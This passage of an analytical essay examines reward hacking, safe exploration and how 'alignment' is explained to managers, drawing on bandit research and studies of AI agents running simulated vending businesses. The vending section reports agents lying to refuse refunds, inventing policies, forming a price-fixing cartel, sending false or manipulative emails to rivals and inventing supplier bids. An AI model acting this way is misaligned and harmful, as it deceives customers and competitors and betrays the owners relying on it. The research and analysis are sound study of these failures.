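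Wang and Huang also conjecture that, above some level of ability, an agent benefits from weakening the evaluation itself, for example by producing work too complicated for the evaluator to judge. They call this the "Campbell regime", after the social scientist Donald Campbell, and contrast it with the "Goodhart regime", in which the agent only shifts effort towards what the evaluation covers. In the Campbell regime, a more capable agent could be less valuable to its principal. They give only a partial argument for this conjecture.

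### How small errors can become large ones

Distortion is mild in the square-root example but can be much worse in other tasks. In *Reward Learning*, lecture notes for a Stanford course, Van Roy (2025) shows that a slight error in a reward can lead to the worst possible behaviour. The error is to reward a means as if it were an end, much as Kerr's managers did.

Van Roy's abstract example can be retold as a story about sales. Suppose a salesperson needs 50 days on average to find a serious buyer. A day of demonstrations then costs the firm 1, and the next day the buyer signs a contract worth 20. Repeating this cycle earns the firm 19 every 52 days, or about 0.37 a day.

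Because demonstrations lead to sales, the manager scores each day of them at +1 instead of −1. Selling normally now scores 21 every 52 days, about 0.40 a day. Giving the same buyer demonstrations forever scores 1 a day, so it is the best strategy under the manager's score, even though it costs the firm 1 a day.

Something similar happened in an experiment on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Researchers trained a system on people's choices between short clips of play. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the system learned to climb the ladder and then stayed at the top. According to Van Roy, people chose clips based on where they expected them to lead, and the system learned to treat getting closer to the key as valuable in itself.

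### Twenty models and a vending machine

The working paper "Robber Bots" (2026) examines what AI agents do when a business gives them a profit goal. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School wrote it with Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in realistic business tasks. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, they had 20 commercially available models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, run a simulated vending machine business for a year.

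Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of crisps and soft drinks. It had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and answer complaints. It paid a daily fee of $2 and a charge for the text it processed, including its own reasoning. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a market in groups of four and could email their rivals. The researchers asked the agents to maximise profit and gave no instructions about whether to follow legal or ethical rules.

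Some agents refused refunds by claiming that a defect was normal product variation. Some invented company policies to avoid accepting returns. Three formed a price-fixing cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which collapsed when one member caught another undercutting the agreed prices. The agents also learned to think less. In their reasoning logs, they went from deciding refunds carefully to dismissing most requests, often without reviewing them.

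Soltes said that the misconduct "was not an accident" and that the agents did it deliberately to maximise profit. The working paper supports this with examples but doesn't measure how common misconduct was, as Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. They counted one kind of behaviour, the emails that competing agents sent each other. Petersson is a co-author of this paper too.

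Li and colleagues analysed 2,583 emails from 20 runs of the competitive version, which involved 13 models. They counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. A language model classified the emails, and a program compared factual claims with the simulator's records. By this standard, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, including at least one in every run. In one of these emails, an agent proposed that all the competitors charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3.00 for water.

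About 65% of the misaligned emails made false factual claims, which may not have been deliberate. None of the 131 reasoning records that Li and colleagues had for these emails explicitly showed an intention to deceive, while 33 of the 87 records for the other misaligned emails did. The records are only summaries and can leave intentions out. Still, it would be a mistake to extend Soltes's judgement about refunds and cartels to every false statement an agent made. Excluding the emails with false claims lowers the share of misaligned emails to 4.4%, though the remaining ones still appear in 17 of the 20 runs.

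Many of the false claims look more like carelessness. The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked in their bank records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had looked at them within the previous simulated day.

A model's profit ranking when it ran a business alone had almost no relationship with the share of its emails that were misaligned. An agent was more likely to send a competitor a misaligned email when the agent was low on stock or had recently received one from that competitor.

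TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that a later model, Claude Opus 5, set a record in the simulation while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. The article cautioned that a simulation doesn't prove the model would behave the same way in a real business.

### Whether this was reward hacking

The misconduct served the goal the researchers had set, whereas reward hacking requires a standard separate from the proxy. If the vending machine's owner wants only money, profit is the standard, and an agent that keeps a customer's refund has served it.

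On that reading, Amodei and colleagues' term "negative side effects" fits better. The vending agents did their job but caused harm along the way, like the robot in their example that knocks over a vase. A clearer case of reward hacking would be an agent that found a bug in the simulator and used it to credit its account twice for each sale.

But few owners want only a high balance at the end of the year. Suppose an agent refuses 100 refunds of $3 each and saves $300. Twenty of the customers never return, and each would have brought in $40 of profit the following year. The year-end balance is $300 higher, but the owner loses $800 of later profit and is $500 worse off overall. In this case, the year-end balance is a proxy for the long-term health of the business, and refusing the refunds is reward hacking in the full sense. To show that this happened, researchers would have to measure the owner's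 wider interests separately from the balance.

Van Roy's use of the term would cover more of these cases. The lecture notes introduce reward hacking with King Midas, who got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. An owner who asked for profit and was then prosecuted for price-fixing would be in much the same position.

The vending agents also differ from the systems in most research on reward hacking because the simulation gave them their goal as an instruction and did not train them on profit. Their behaviour shows how trained models interpret a business goal, but it can't show which training rewards led to that interpretation.

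The choice of term affects the remedy. If the problem is an incomplete instruction, the obvious first step is to add what is missing. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), pricing agents told to maximise profit charged an average of $1.55. Their "profit gain", which in this literature usually runs from 0 for normal competition to 1 for a monopoly, was 0.20. When the instructions also told them to avoid collusion, the average price fell to $1.47 and the profit gain to zero.

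Adding a rule doesn't always work well. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that AI agents were far more likely than human ones to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. The wording of a rule can also defeat its purpose. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants and found that stating the penalty for breaking a law can turn a duty into a calculation that favours breaking it. Economists have seen this effect in people. When some Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late.

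The hypocrisy Kerr described also matters here. In the same 13 studies by Köbis and colleagues, with more than 8,000 participants, people cheated more when they could hand the task to an AI system. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* adds that they were especially likely to cheat when they only had to set a high-level goal and did not have to ask for dishonesty. A manager who tells an agent to maximise profit may sincerely want honest profit, or may be glad not to know how the agent earns it. The instruction is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the agent departed from what the manager wanted.

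Online reputation is a clearer example of a proxy in commerce, because buyers use a seller's rating to judge the seller's honesty. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, AI agents in a simulated online market exploited weaknesses in the reputation system without being told to. Enforcing sellers' warranties reduced the deception. Buyers lose when they rely on a rating that no longer reflects the seller's honesty, whether or not the seller's owner is happy with the result.

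### Reinforcement learning explained to executives

Incidents in the summer of 2026 brought misbehaving AI agents into the business press, including Fortune (2026) and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026). The *Harvard Business Review* article *5 Rules to Manage AI’s Unintended Consequences* (2021) had already explained the underlying mechanism to executives, using social media as its main example. A platform's algorithm tries different ways of promoting posts, with views as its reward function, and does more of whatever attracts more views. Provocative posts attract many views, so the algorithm learns to favour them.

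This is a good short account of learning by reward, and it gives executives the correct term for what they may need to change, but it redefines "policy". In AI research, a policy is what the system has learned to do in each situation. In the article, an agent's "policies" are its reward, the situations in which it operates and the actions open to it, taken together. This is closer to what a company means by a policy, the rules managers set for staff. An executive who asks engineers to "modify the policy" may mean adding a restriction, while the engineers may think they are being asked to retrain the system.

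The author of the article gives five rules:

1. Assume that the agent will affect people's behaviour in unforeseen ways.
2. Look systematically for departures from what you expected.
3. Interview the people who deal with the agent's output.
4. If the agent encourages bad behaviour, modify its policies.
5. If that fails, change the reward function.

The author's company built an agent that picked out suspicious accounting transactions and put the riskiest first in human analysts' queue. Review times fell as intended, but they also fell for the most complicated transactions, which should have taken longer. Interviews showed that the analysts thought the agent was doing more of the checking than it was. The company then had the agent track how long analysts spent on each transaction, challenge conclusions they had reached too quickly and send some cases to a supervisor. After that, analysts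 dismissed far fewer serious problems.

The company found and fixed a real fault, which was that people trusted the agent too much. This was not reward hacking, because nothing in the account suggests that the agent had found a loophole in its score. If the company had judged the project only by review time, it would have repeated Kerr's folly by counting faster reviews as success while the checking got worse.

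The order of the last two rules is questionable for reward hacking, because the fault lies in the score and the article recommends changing the score only after everything else has failed. The author's reason is practical. Companies tend to treat the reward function as untouchable, and engineers can adjust the agent's options more easily. Restricting those options can also work. If the support worker may spend no more than five hours on tickets, a higher ticket count always means more value, and the manager can keep the bonus. But the manager has to know that the limit should be five, and can't learn that from the ticket count.

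For social media, the author concludes that platforms may have to change what their algorithms are rewarded for, even if that means changing their business model. The algorithms had increased growth and revenue, as the companies wanted, while much of the harm fell on the public. A more accurate measure of revenue would not have helped, because the companies would first have had to choose a different goal.

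## Safe exploration and business experiments

A platform's algorithm learns what to promote by trying things out on people, and it can harm them in the process. AI researchers use the term "safe exploration" for keeping such harm within a limit. The term seems to have spread less in business research than "value alignment" has. Business scholars already used "exploration" in another sense, and researchers who worked on limiting the damage from a firm's experiments gave the problem other names.

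### What "exploration" already meant

The older sense of "exploration" comes from the organisation theorist James March. His paper *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991) contrasted "the exploration of new possibilities" with "the exploitation of old certainties". Exploration includes search, experimentation, risk taking and play. Exploitation includes refinement, efficiency and carrying out what the organisation already knows how to do. An organisation needs both, but they compete for the same money and attention.

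March worried that organisations explore too little. Improving a familiar product brings returns sooner and more reliably than looking for a new one, so firms learn from experience to keep improving the familiar one, even when a better product exists.

In one of March's simulations, 50 people and an official "code" of beliefs learned from each other about a reality with 30 features. The code was most accurate when it changed quickly and people adopted it slowly, because it could learn only from people who still disagreed with it. In groups that mixed fast and slow learners, the slow learners contributed most of the gains from varied beliefs, but the fast learners got most of the benefit.

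In reinforcement learning, a system explores when, in order to learn, it takes an action that looks worse than the best one it knows. March describes almost the same choice, in which an investor who doesn't know how well several opportunities pay must divide money between finding out and backing the one that looks best. AI researchers call this a *bandit problem*. The two senses of "exploration" are therefore much closer than the senses of "alignment" in "strategic alignment" and "AI alignment".

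The two uses of "exploration" differ in the harm people worry about. March mentions "the costs of experimentation", but mainly as a burden on the organisation that experiments, while AI researchers worry about accidents such as a robot helicopter crashing into somebody's property. A manager who knows March's work could easily take "safe exploration" to mean cautious innovation, which is close to what March warned against.

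### How far the phrase travelled

Two web searches for "safe exploration" in information systems research returned only one title containing the phrase from an outlet with "information systems" in its name, and that outlet was a computer science journal. One search included the names of the journals *Information Systems Research* and *MIS Quarterly*, and the other included the online library of the Association for Information Systems and its conferences ICIS and ECIS. A separate search for safe exploration in dynamic pricing, where sellers keep adjusting prices, returned eight preprints, but none of the excerpts shown contained the phrase.

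The search results suggest that the term is rare in the field's leading outlets, but they can't show that nobody uses it. The searches did not cover journal databases, the Bled conference, *Electronic Markets* or other electronic business outlets, and a web search can miss a phrase in the middle of an article.

*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) describes a way for a search engine to keep its current ranking method running while a new one learns from records of the current method's results and users' clicks. The new method takes over only when a cautious estimate of its performance is at least as high as an optimistic estimate of the current one's. "Safe" here means no worse than what users already have, so a search engine that already misleads people could count as safe. Jagerman and colleagues also say that their method "never" performs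 worse, but they prove a weaker claim. With the setting used in their experiments, the probability of not deploying a worse method is at least 90% at any given time.

Business readers could have met the idea outside academic journals. *The dangers of reinforcement learning in the real world* (2019), a blog post by the AI company Faculty, explains "unsafe exploration" with a trading agent that causes a market crash while trying out a radical strategy. This example keeps the technical meaning. The post's other business example is less clear. A hospital's scheduling agent switches to a more efficient policy, and more cases of a disease go undetected. If the switch is a trial, this is unsafe exploration, but if the hospital keeps the new schedule, the problem is an objective that doesn't account for missed diagnoses.

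### A floor under revenue

Work on *conservative bandits* most directly connects the technical idea of safe exploration to a commercial problem. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical company, Zonlex, that wants an algorithm to find the most profitable content for its website. Zonlex needs cash to operate, so it can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point, but ordinary bandit algorithms experiment wildly at first. The paper presents its solution as a new approach to safe exploration.

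Their rule requires that

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t for every t.

Here μ(1) is the average revenue expected from the option used on day 1, and so on for later days. μ₀ is the average daily revenue from the usual option, and α is the share of that revenue the firm is willing to lose.

Take a shop that earns 100 a day at its usual price and sets α at 5%. Its total revenue must never fall below 95 times the number of days so far. It wants to spend a day testing a new price that might earn nothing. If it ran the test on day 19, it could end the day with only the 1,800 earned over the first 18 days, which is below the floor of 1,805, so it must wait. On day 20 it would have at least the 1,900 earned over the first 19 days, which equals the floor, so it can go ahead.

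When the shop can next try an unknown price depends on how the trial goes:

| Revenue on day 20 | Total after day 20 | Next trial allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,900 | Day 40 |
| 80 | 1,980 | Day 24 |
| 120 | 2,020 | Day 21 |

Each ordinary day adds 5 to the shop's margin above the floor, and a day without revenue uses up 95. Prior knowledge shortens the wait. If past sales showed that the new price would earn at least 60, the shop could try it on day 8, when that 60 plus the 700 earned over the first seven days would equal the floor of 760. Amodei and colleagues make a similar point about prior knowledge, using the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book.

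The shop could also start on day 1 by showing the new price to 5% of its customers. If customers are alike, it would still expect at least 95 a day. This is an A/B test, in which a firm gives randomly chosen customers a new version and compares them with the rest. Wu and colleagues object that the test may take too long to distinguish two options that earn almost the same, and a firm that stops early may miss the better one.

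Wu and colleagues' algorithm tries a promising option if, by a cautious estimate, the total will stay above the floor, and otherwise returns to the usual one. A simpler method would build up the whole margin first and then experiment freely. Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm loses less in the worst case, because the floor adds a fixed amount to the losses from learning instead of multiplying them.

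This setting has all three parts of safe exploration's technical core: a learner that has to act, harm from its trials, and a limit that holds throughout. The harm, however, is now the firm's lost revenue. Later papers keep this interpretation. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) uses "the company's strategy" as the safe baseline, and *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) describes α as "the weight we place on safety in exploration".

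The arithmetic also assumes that a bad day doesn't affect later sales. If the failed trial on day 20 drove customers away, so that the usual price brought in only 90 the next day, the total would be 1,990. The shop would break its rule, which sets a floor of 1,995, even though it had returned to its usual price. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) identifies this difficulty in settings where actions change what happens later, so returning to the baseline may not immediately rebuild the margin.

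### Limits on releases and price changes

Technology companies often release an update to a few users first and then to more. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes how to calculate the number of users who should get the update at each stage. The firm chooses a budget for losses and a limit on the "risk of ruin", the probability of using up that budget. With a budget of $10,000 and a limit of 5%, the total loss must stay under $10,000 with a probability of at least 95%.

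The loss is the difference between how users behaved with the update and how they would have behaved without it. The firm can't observe how they would have behaved without it, so the algorithm estimates this from users who kept the old version. After each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget is left and makes the next group as large as the risk allows, up to half of all users. In a release with five equal stages, a total risk of 5% leaves about 1% for each.

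This is a close equivalent of safe exploration under another name. It limits the probability of a large loss but not its size. In the worst 5% of cases, the firm could lose $11,000 or $11 million.

Other firms limit the number of trials instead. In *Dynamic Pricing and Demand Learning with Limited Price Experimentation*, a seller doesn't know how demand responds to price and may change the price only a fixed number of times. Groupon, an online marketplace for daily deals, used the paper's method, and a field study found a significant effect on revenue and bookings. According to *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (2019), Groupon limited price changes because they were hard to implement or because it feared confusing customers and getting complaints. This kind of limit is further from safe exploration, since a seller could make one disastrous change and still comply.

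### What revenue doesn't record

Imagine that the shop is a pharmacy. Each day 20 patients buy an inhaler at 5 each, which brings in the usual 100. On day 20 the pharmacy tries two different prices in two versions of the story:

| Price | Patients who buy | Revenue | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 120 | 12 of the usual 20 go without |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 5 more get an inhaler, and everyone pays less |

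Under the revenue rule, the high price is a success that allows another experiment the next day, and the low price is a loss. A similar reversal appears in the language of some pricing research. *Dynamic Online Pricing with Incomplete Information Using Multiarmed Bandit Experiments* warns of high opportunity costs when many customers see "suboptimal prices", but a price can be suboptimal for the seller because it is a bargain for the customer.

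Some commercial limits do protect customers. *Phase Transitions in Learning and Earning under Price Protection Guarantee* (2022) studies sellers who refund the difference if the price drops within a set period after a purchase. If the pharmacy returned to its usual price within that period, the eight patients who paid 15 would each get 10 back, but the 12 who bought nothing would get no refund.

A floor on total revenue also lets good days for some customers offset a bad day for others. The patients who come on day 20 gain nothing from the 19 normal days before it. For cases where exploration puts people's welfare at risk, a research summary from Amii (2022), a Canadian AI institute, describes a stricter rule that requires the expected value to stay above a threshold in every round. This prevents a system from using earlier good rounds to offset a terrible one, though individuals can still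 be unlucky because the threshold applies to an expected value.

The information systems paper *Taking the Person Seriously* (Greene, Shmueli and Ray, 2023) examines platforms that use reinforcement learning to personalise what each user sees. These platforms show some items at random to learn more about users' preferences. The paper discusses the users who, by chance, receive a long run of poor choices as a result. If a platform picks 5% of items at random, the chance that someone's next five items are all random is about one in 3.2 million. Among 100 million users, that would happen to about 31 people.

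Greene and colleagues list this danger under "unfairness and safety". They propose simulators so that researchers can study these algorithms with fewer live trials on people. Amodei and colleagues also recommend simulation but expect that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary. Learning from stored records of past behaviour could also reduce live trials, but it may harm users' privacy because, as Greene and colleagues warn, it encourages platforms to hoard personal data.

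Researchers can also measure harm to people separately from the firm's results. *Ethical Bandits* uses data from Yahoo to examine how far standard bandit algorithms can lead to discrimination against minorities. It compares algorithms by the firm's reward, consumers' benefit and a new measure called "ethical regret".

### Testing cars on public roads

A limit on harm is useful only if people enforce it. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compare failures of real systems with three of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues described. Their example for safe exploration is the self-driving car. Companies improve their driving software with data from cars on public roads, which endangers pedestrians and other drivers.

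In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator, who was supposed to step in, was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved on past trips but rarely did. According to Raji and Dobbe, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

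Raji and Dobbe's other example is a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over but was not ready to. They report that the NTSB's findings included the driver's overreliance on the system and Tesla's ineffective way of checking that drivers were paying attention.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that the main problem in both cases was how people engaged with the safety features, not whether the features worked technically. They argue that AI safety research concentrates on what developers control, such as the reward function and training conditions. It therefore neglects mistakes in building and maintaining systems and gives little say to the people a system may harm. They want researchers to check their categories against real cases, and they want a wide range of people to help set safety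 requirements for public spaces.

Neither crash clearly involved exploration in the technical sense, since nothing in Raji and Dobbe's account suggests that either car tried an unfamiliar manoeuvre to see what would happen. Both cars misread what was in front of them, which may fit better under another of the 2016 problems, how systems cope with situations unlike those in their training. "Exploration" makes more sense if the learner is the company, which put cars on the road partly to gather data, and a business scholar would probably see it that way too.

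The narrower definition is useful because it makes the problem measurable. Amodei and colleagues wanted to avoid speculative discussions that lack precision. They proposed a set of test environments containing dangers that a careless system would run into but a clever one could foresee, so that researchers could compare methods under the same conditions. Wu and colleagues could prove that their algorithm stays above the floor only because they had defined exactly what counts as a loss, and no similar proof is possible for a safety culture.

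Amodei and colleagues considered human supervision and foresaw that a system might take too many risky actions, or take them too quickly, for people to check. Uber's failure was more ordinary. Its managers had a way to check but seldom used it, which a technical test of the car would not have revealed.

But much of what Raji and Dobbe want to include is measurable too. Uber could have counted the share of trips that its managers reviewed. Li and colleagues' method can handle other definitions of cost, so a firm could define cost as harm to customers and set a budget for it. The pharmacy could decide to stop any trial once two patients had left without an inhaler they needed. That limit would be as exact as its revenue floor, though no experiment could show whether two was an acceptable number.

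## What managers are told about alignment, and how labels affect their checking

A pharmacy manager who had to set such a limit would probably read a supplier's website or an analyst's blog before a paper on bandit algorithms. These pages show how "alignment" is explained to the people who buy and supervise AI systems. The pages aren't authoritative sources on AI, and their publishers often have something to sell.

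### Three definitions for a business audience

In *What is AI alignment?*, an explainer on IBM's website, Jonker and Gomstyn (2024) call alignment "the process of encoding human values and goals into AI models". An analyst at the research firm Forrester urges its business clients to take the subject seriously in a blog post, *We’re Launching Research On AI Alignment And Trust*. In *AI value alignment*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Larsen and Dignum want AI systems to follow "shared human values and ethical principles".

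| | Whose aims are the standard | Failures included |
|---|---|---|
| IBM (Jonker and Gomstyn) | People's in general, the creators' or the organisation's, depending on the passage | Bias, reward hacking, misinformation and polarisation, threats to human existence |
| Forrester | The organisation's | Bias, reward hacking, manipulation, seeking power |
| World Economic Forum (Larsen and Dignum) | Society's, adjusted to local culture and law | Unfair treatment, loss of privacy, lack of transparency, crossing agreed "red lines" |

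The IBM page first describes alignment in terms of human values, then in terms of the creators' original intent, and later says that good governance keeps AI tools in line with an organisation's own values and goals. Jonker and Gomstyn ask whose values should take precedence and note that even members of one family may disagree, but they do not answer the question.

Their account of reward hacking is mostly accurate. They describe a system that finds a loophole in its reward function without meeting the developers' goal, such as the boat that circled for points. But they also say the boat had an "emergent goal" of getting the highest score, which blurs the distinction between reward hacking and reward-seeking.

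The list of risks is more confusing. Reward hacking is a way for a system to fail, while the other three entries are kinds of harm, and one entry can cause another. For example, the misinformation entry describes social media software that promotes attention-grabbing falsehoods because developers train it to maximise engagement. If the company wanted satisfied users and treated engagement as a sign of satisfaction, this is also reward hacking, as in the boat example. A manager who reads the list as four separate problems might not make the connection.

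The World Economic Forum article concentrates on differences between societies and doesn't mention reward hacking or proxies. For instance, lenders in some places judge people by their standing in the community, while lenders elsewhere consider only their financial record. Larsen and Dignum therefore recommend local training data and regular audits, using measures such as the disparate impact ratio. If a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another, the ratio is 0.7. This is a concrete test, but it doesn't show why the gap exists.

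They also say that reinforcement learning from human feedback lets developers "integrate human values directly" into AI systems. The method is less direct than that, because people's ratings of answers are only a proxy for their values.

### From human interests to organisational values

Forrester quotes a definition by Richard Ngo, an AI researcher at OpenAI at the time, and then offers its own version, "interpreted for business". The two differ in three places:

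| | Ngo | Forrester's business version |
|---|---|---|
| What the system should do | "pursue goals that match" the standard | be "achieving its intended goals" |
| The standard | "human values or interests" | "organizational values" |
| What should not happen | The system pursues "unintended and undesirable goals" | The system acts in ways that are "unintended and harmful" |

Ngo defines alignment by the goal a system pursues, whether or not the system reaches it, while Forrester defines it by what the system achieves. A sales forecasting tool that is often wrong would count as misaligned under Forrester's definition, even if it was wrong only because sales are hard to predict.

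Changing the standard narrows the group of people whose interests count. The word "harmful" still covers harm to outsiders, but only if the harm is also unintended. Suppose a gym chain tells its chatbot to stop members from cancelling, and the chatbot hides the cancellation page. The chain wanted this, and its stated values may not rule it out, so the chatbot could be fully aligned in Forrester's sense. Under Ngo's definition, someone could at least object that the chatbot works against the members' interests.

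The last change, from goals to actions, is practical because managers can observe what a system does but not what it aims at. However, a definition based on actions would not cover a reward-seeking model until it did damage.

The rest of the post goes further than its definition, warning of systems that manipulate people in pursuit of hidden intermediate goals and compete with them for resources. These warnings concern what a system pursues, which the business version no longer mentions. The post also refers to "context-aware reward hacking" without explaining it, so a manager learns that the danger exists but not that it starts with a badly chosen score.

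### Ten business examples, sorted by cause

*AI and management* (Boncella, 2024), a tutorial in *Issues in Information Systems*, applies the alignment problem to managers' decisions. Boncella defines this as the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values, ethics and intentions, citing Russell's book and Amodei and colleagues' paper, among others. The definition has five components: defining objectives, embedding values, safety in unfamiliar conditions, long-term consequences and interpreting human preferences.

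The tutorial then gives ten examples from business processes, without sorting them by cause. Their short descriptions suggest this division:

| Likely cause | Boncella's examples |
|---|---|
| Biased data | Recruitment software that learns from past hiring; predictive policing; loan approval that discriminates |
| Wrong objective | Trading software that makes short-term profits but does long-term harm; supply chain software that overemphasises costs; marketing that manipulates customers |
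| Plain error | Credit scores that rely on poor predictors; chatbots that misread customers' emotions; medical advice from incomplete data |
| None of these | Software that invades employees' privacy by monitoring them |

Some of these examples could go in other rows. Boncella's credit scoring system penalises people for where they live or how they handled money in the past, although these facts may not predict whether they will repay. This is an error if the facts are just poor predictors, but it is biased data if earlier lenders treated certain districts unfairly and the software learned from their records. The loan approval example has no stated cause, so its place in the first row is a guess.

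The trading example is the closest to reward hacking, because software that maximises short-term profit as a proxy for long-term results can damage those results. But Boncella also mentions market crashes, which largely harm other people, and a firm that profited from a crash might have no complaint about its software. In the monitoring example, the software may work exactly as the employer intended, in which case the employees' dispute is with the employer.

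Boncella describes the technical mechanism in a table of AI methods: reinforcement learning can find "shortcuts" to high rewards, and evolutionary algorithms, which improve solutions by mutation and selection, can exploit loopholes in the score they are meant to raise. But the ten business examples don't refer back to the table, so readers have to work out for themselves that such shortcuts may explain how trading software can do harm.

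A later table matches types of decision with "alignment issues" and widens the term much more. One issue is a sales chart whose vertical axis doesn't start at zero, so that growth looks larger than it is. Others are a fraud detector that flags genuine purchases and software that misinterprets the phrase "below-average sales". The chart is misleading, but it doesn't optimise anything, and the remedy is to redraw it. A meaning of alignment broad enough to include this chart could cover almost any fault in business software.

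In Boncella's defence, the tutorial is meant to guide research, and interpreting people's preferences is one of its five components. Software that misinterprets a question does fail to do what the user intended, but it needs a different fix from software that interprets the question correctly and has learned to give a flattering answer.

### Competence as a kind of alignment

Boncella's tutorial includes ordinary errors under alignment without discussing whether they belong there. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), by a team at IBM Research, deliberately widens the term to include *competence*, which it divides into knowledge, skills and behaviours. For an office assistant, knowledge might include the company's travel budget, a skill might be summarising emails, and a behaviour might be getting a manager's approval before booking air tickets.

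Varshney and colleagues say that leading developers mostly align their models with one general set of values, usually helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and apply it everywhere. They cite studies showing that the results favour dominant cultures, and they argue that different groups need different things from a model. For example, a hypothetical mental health counselling system might emphasise individual therapy in the United States and family-oriented approaches in China.

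Another reason is technical. Developers adapt a model after its initial training, which can add knowledge and skills as well as values, and each needs different data. Models often learn knowledge best from many questions and answers about a text, skills from repeated examples, and behaviours from people's preferences together with realistic scenarios. A team that treats all three as one task may collect the wrong data.

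Two further dimensions of the framework are whether the alignment should hold everywhere or only in a particular time and place, and how many people it is for, from a single user to everyone. A narrow scope may avoid some conflicts over values, though the paper doesn't explain how to choose the scope.

Varshney and colleagues call alignment an "empty signifier", a phrase from earlier work for a term with no settled meaning that different groups use for their own purposes. They don't claim to preserve an exact meaning, and their approach resembles Sartori's advice to widen a concept openly. They also keep the concept's parts separate, so a team can say that a model lacks a skill, or that it has the skill but behaves badly.

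As a result, "misaligned" no longer distinguishes a system that can't do a task from one that does it well but for the wrong purpose. Safety researchers need that distinction because greater ability can make a bad goal more dangerous. If the assistant books flights without approval, teaching it to find flights faster will help it break the rule more often. To preserve the distinction, managers who adopt the IBM Research framework would have to keep its subdivisions as well as the word "alignment".

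### How a wrong diagnosis can lead to a wrong remedy

Distinguishing between the causes matters because a remedy for one can make another worse. The example below uses invented numbers and is not a finding about real lenders.

A lender has 100 applicants and enough money for 50 loans. Half the applicants are reliable, and each would earn the lender 50 in the first year and 200 over the whole loan. The other half are struggling. Each would bring in 120 in the first year, mostly in late fees, but would then default, and the lender would lose 300 overall on the loan.

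The lender wants profit over the whole loan, but its software selects applicants for first-year income, which favors applicants who will pay late. With rough data, the software classifies 60% of each group correctly, so the lender makes loans to 30 struggling applicants and 20 reliable ones and loses 5,000.

A manager who has heard that AI failures come from bad data might now pay for better data. The software then classifies 90% of each group correctly and lends to 45 struggling applicants and only five reliable ones, which increases the loss to 12,500.

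| What the software selects for | Result with rough data | Result with better data |
|---|---|---|
| First-year income | −5,000 | −12,500 |
| Profit over the whole loan | 0 | +7,500 |

Better data is worth buying only after the lender has changed the objective. If the lender bought it before then, the purchase would still look successful on the software's own score, because first-year income would rise from 4,600 to 5,650.

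Larsen and Dignum suggest using local training data for credit scoring. That would be good advice for a lender whose records misrepresent a region, but here it would help the software find more people to harm. With Forrester's definition, the manager could recognise that something was wrong, since the software isn't achieving the lender's goal, but wouldn't know where to look. The IBM page's account of reward hacking would be more useful because it directs attention to the gap between a score and what the developers wanted.

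A firm can also make the opposite mistake of changing the software's objective without getting the new evidence it needs. For example, an engineering firm that has hardly ever hired women might change its recruitment software's objective from "resembles past hires" to "performs well after five years". This is a better objective, but the firm has few records of how women performed there, so the software may still judge them badly.

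To find out which problem it has, the lender could track whole-loan profit separately from first-year income. If one falls while the other rises, the problem is probably the objective. To check for biased records, it could lend to a small random group of the people its software rejects and see how many repay. This test is a form of exploration, so the lender should limit the possible harm to borrowers who can't afford the loan.

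### An experiment with an "AI employee"

The IBM, Forrester and World Economic Forum texts and Boncella's tutorial don't report what managers understood after reading them. There is experimental evidence on a different choice of words, whether a company calls its AI system a tool or an employee.

*Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a page by the consulting firm BCG, summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article and refers to a study of more than 1,200 managers. It reports that when the researchers presented AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors, took 9 percentage points less responsibility for errors themselves and assigned 8 points more to the AI.

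*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by researchers at Boston University and BCG's research institute, surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. In the survey, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation chart or workflow chart.

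They use "AI employee" to mean an AI agent with a formal role. Their imaginary example, Heath Ledger, works in a finance department. It matches invoices to purchase orders, drafts approval memos and gets monthly performance reviews, but a human manager must approve each payment.

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. The documents were the same in all three groups, but the introduction differed:

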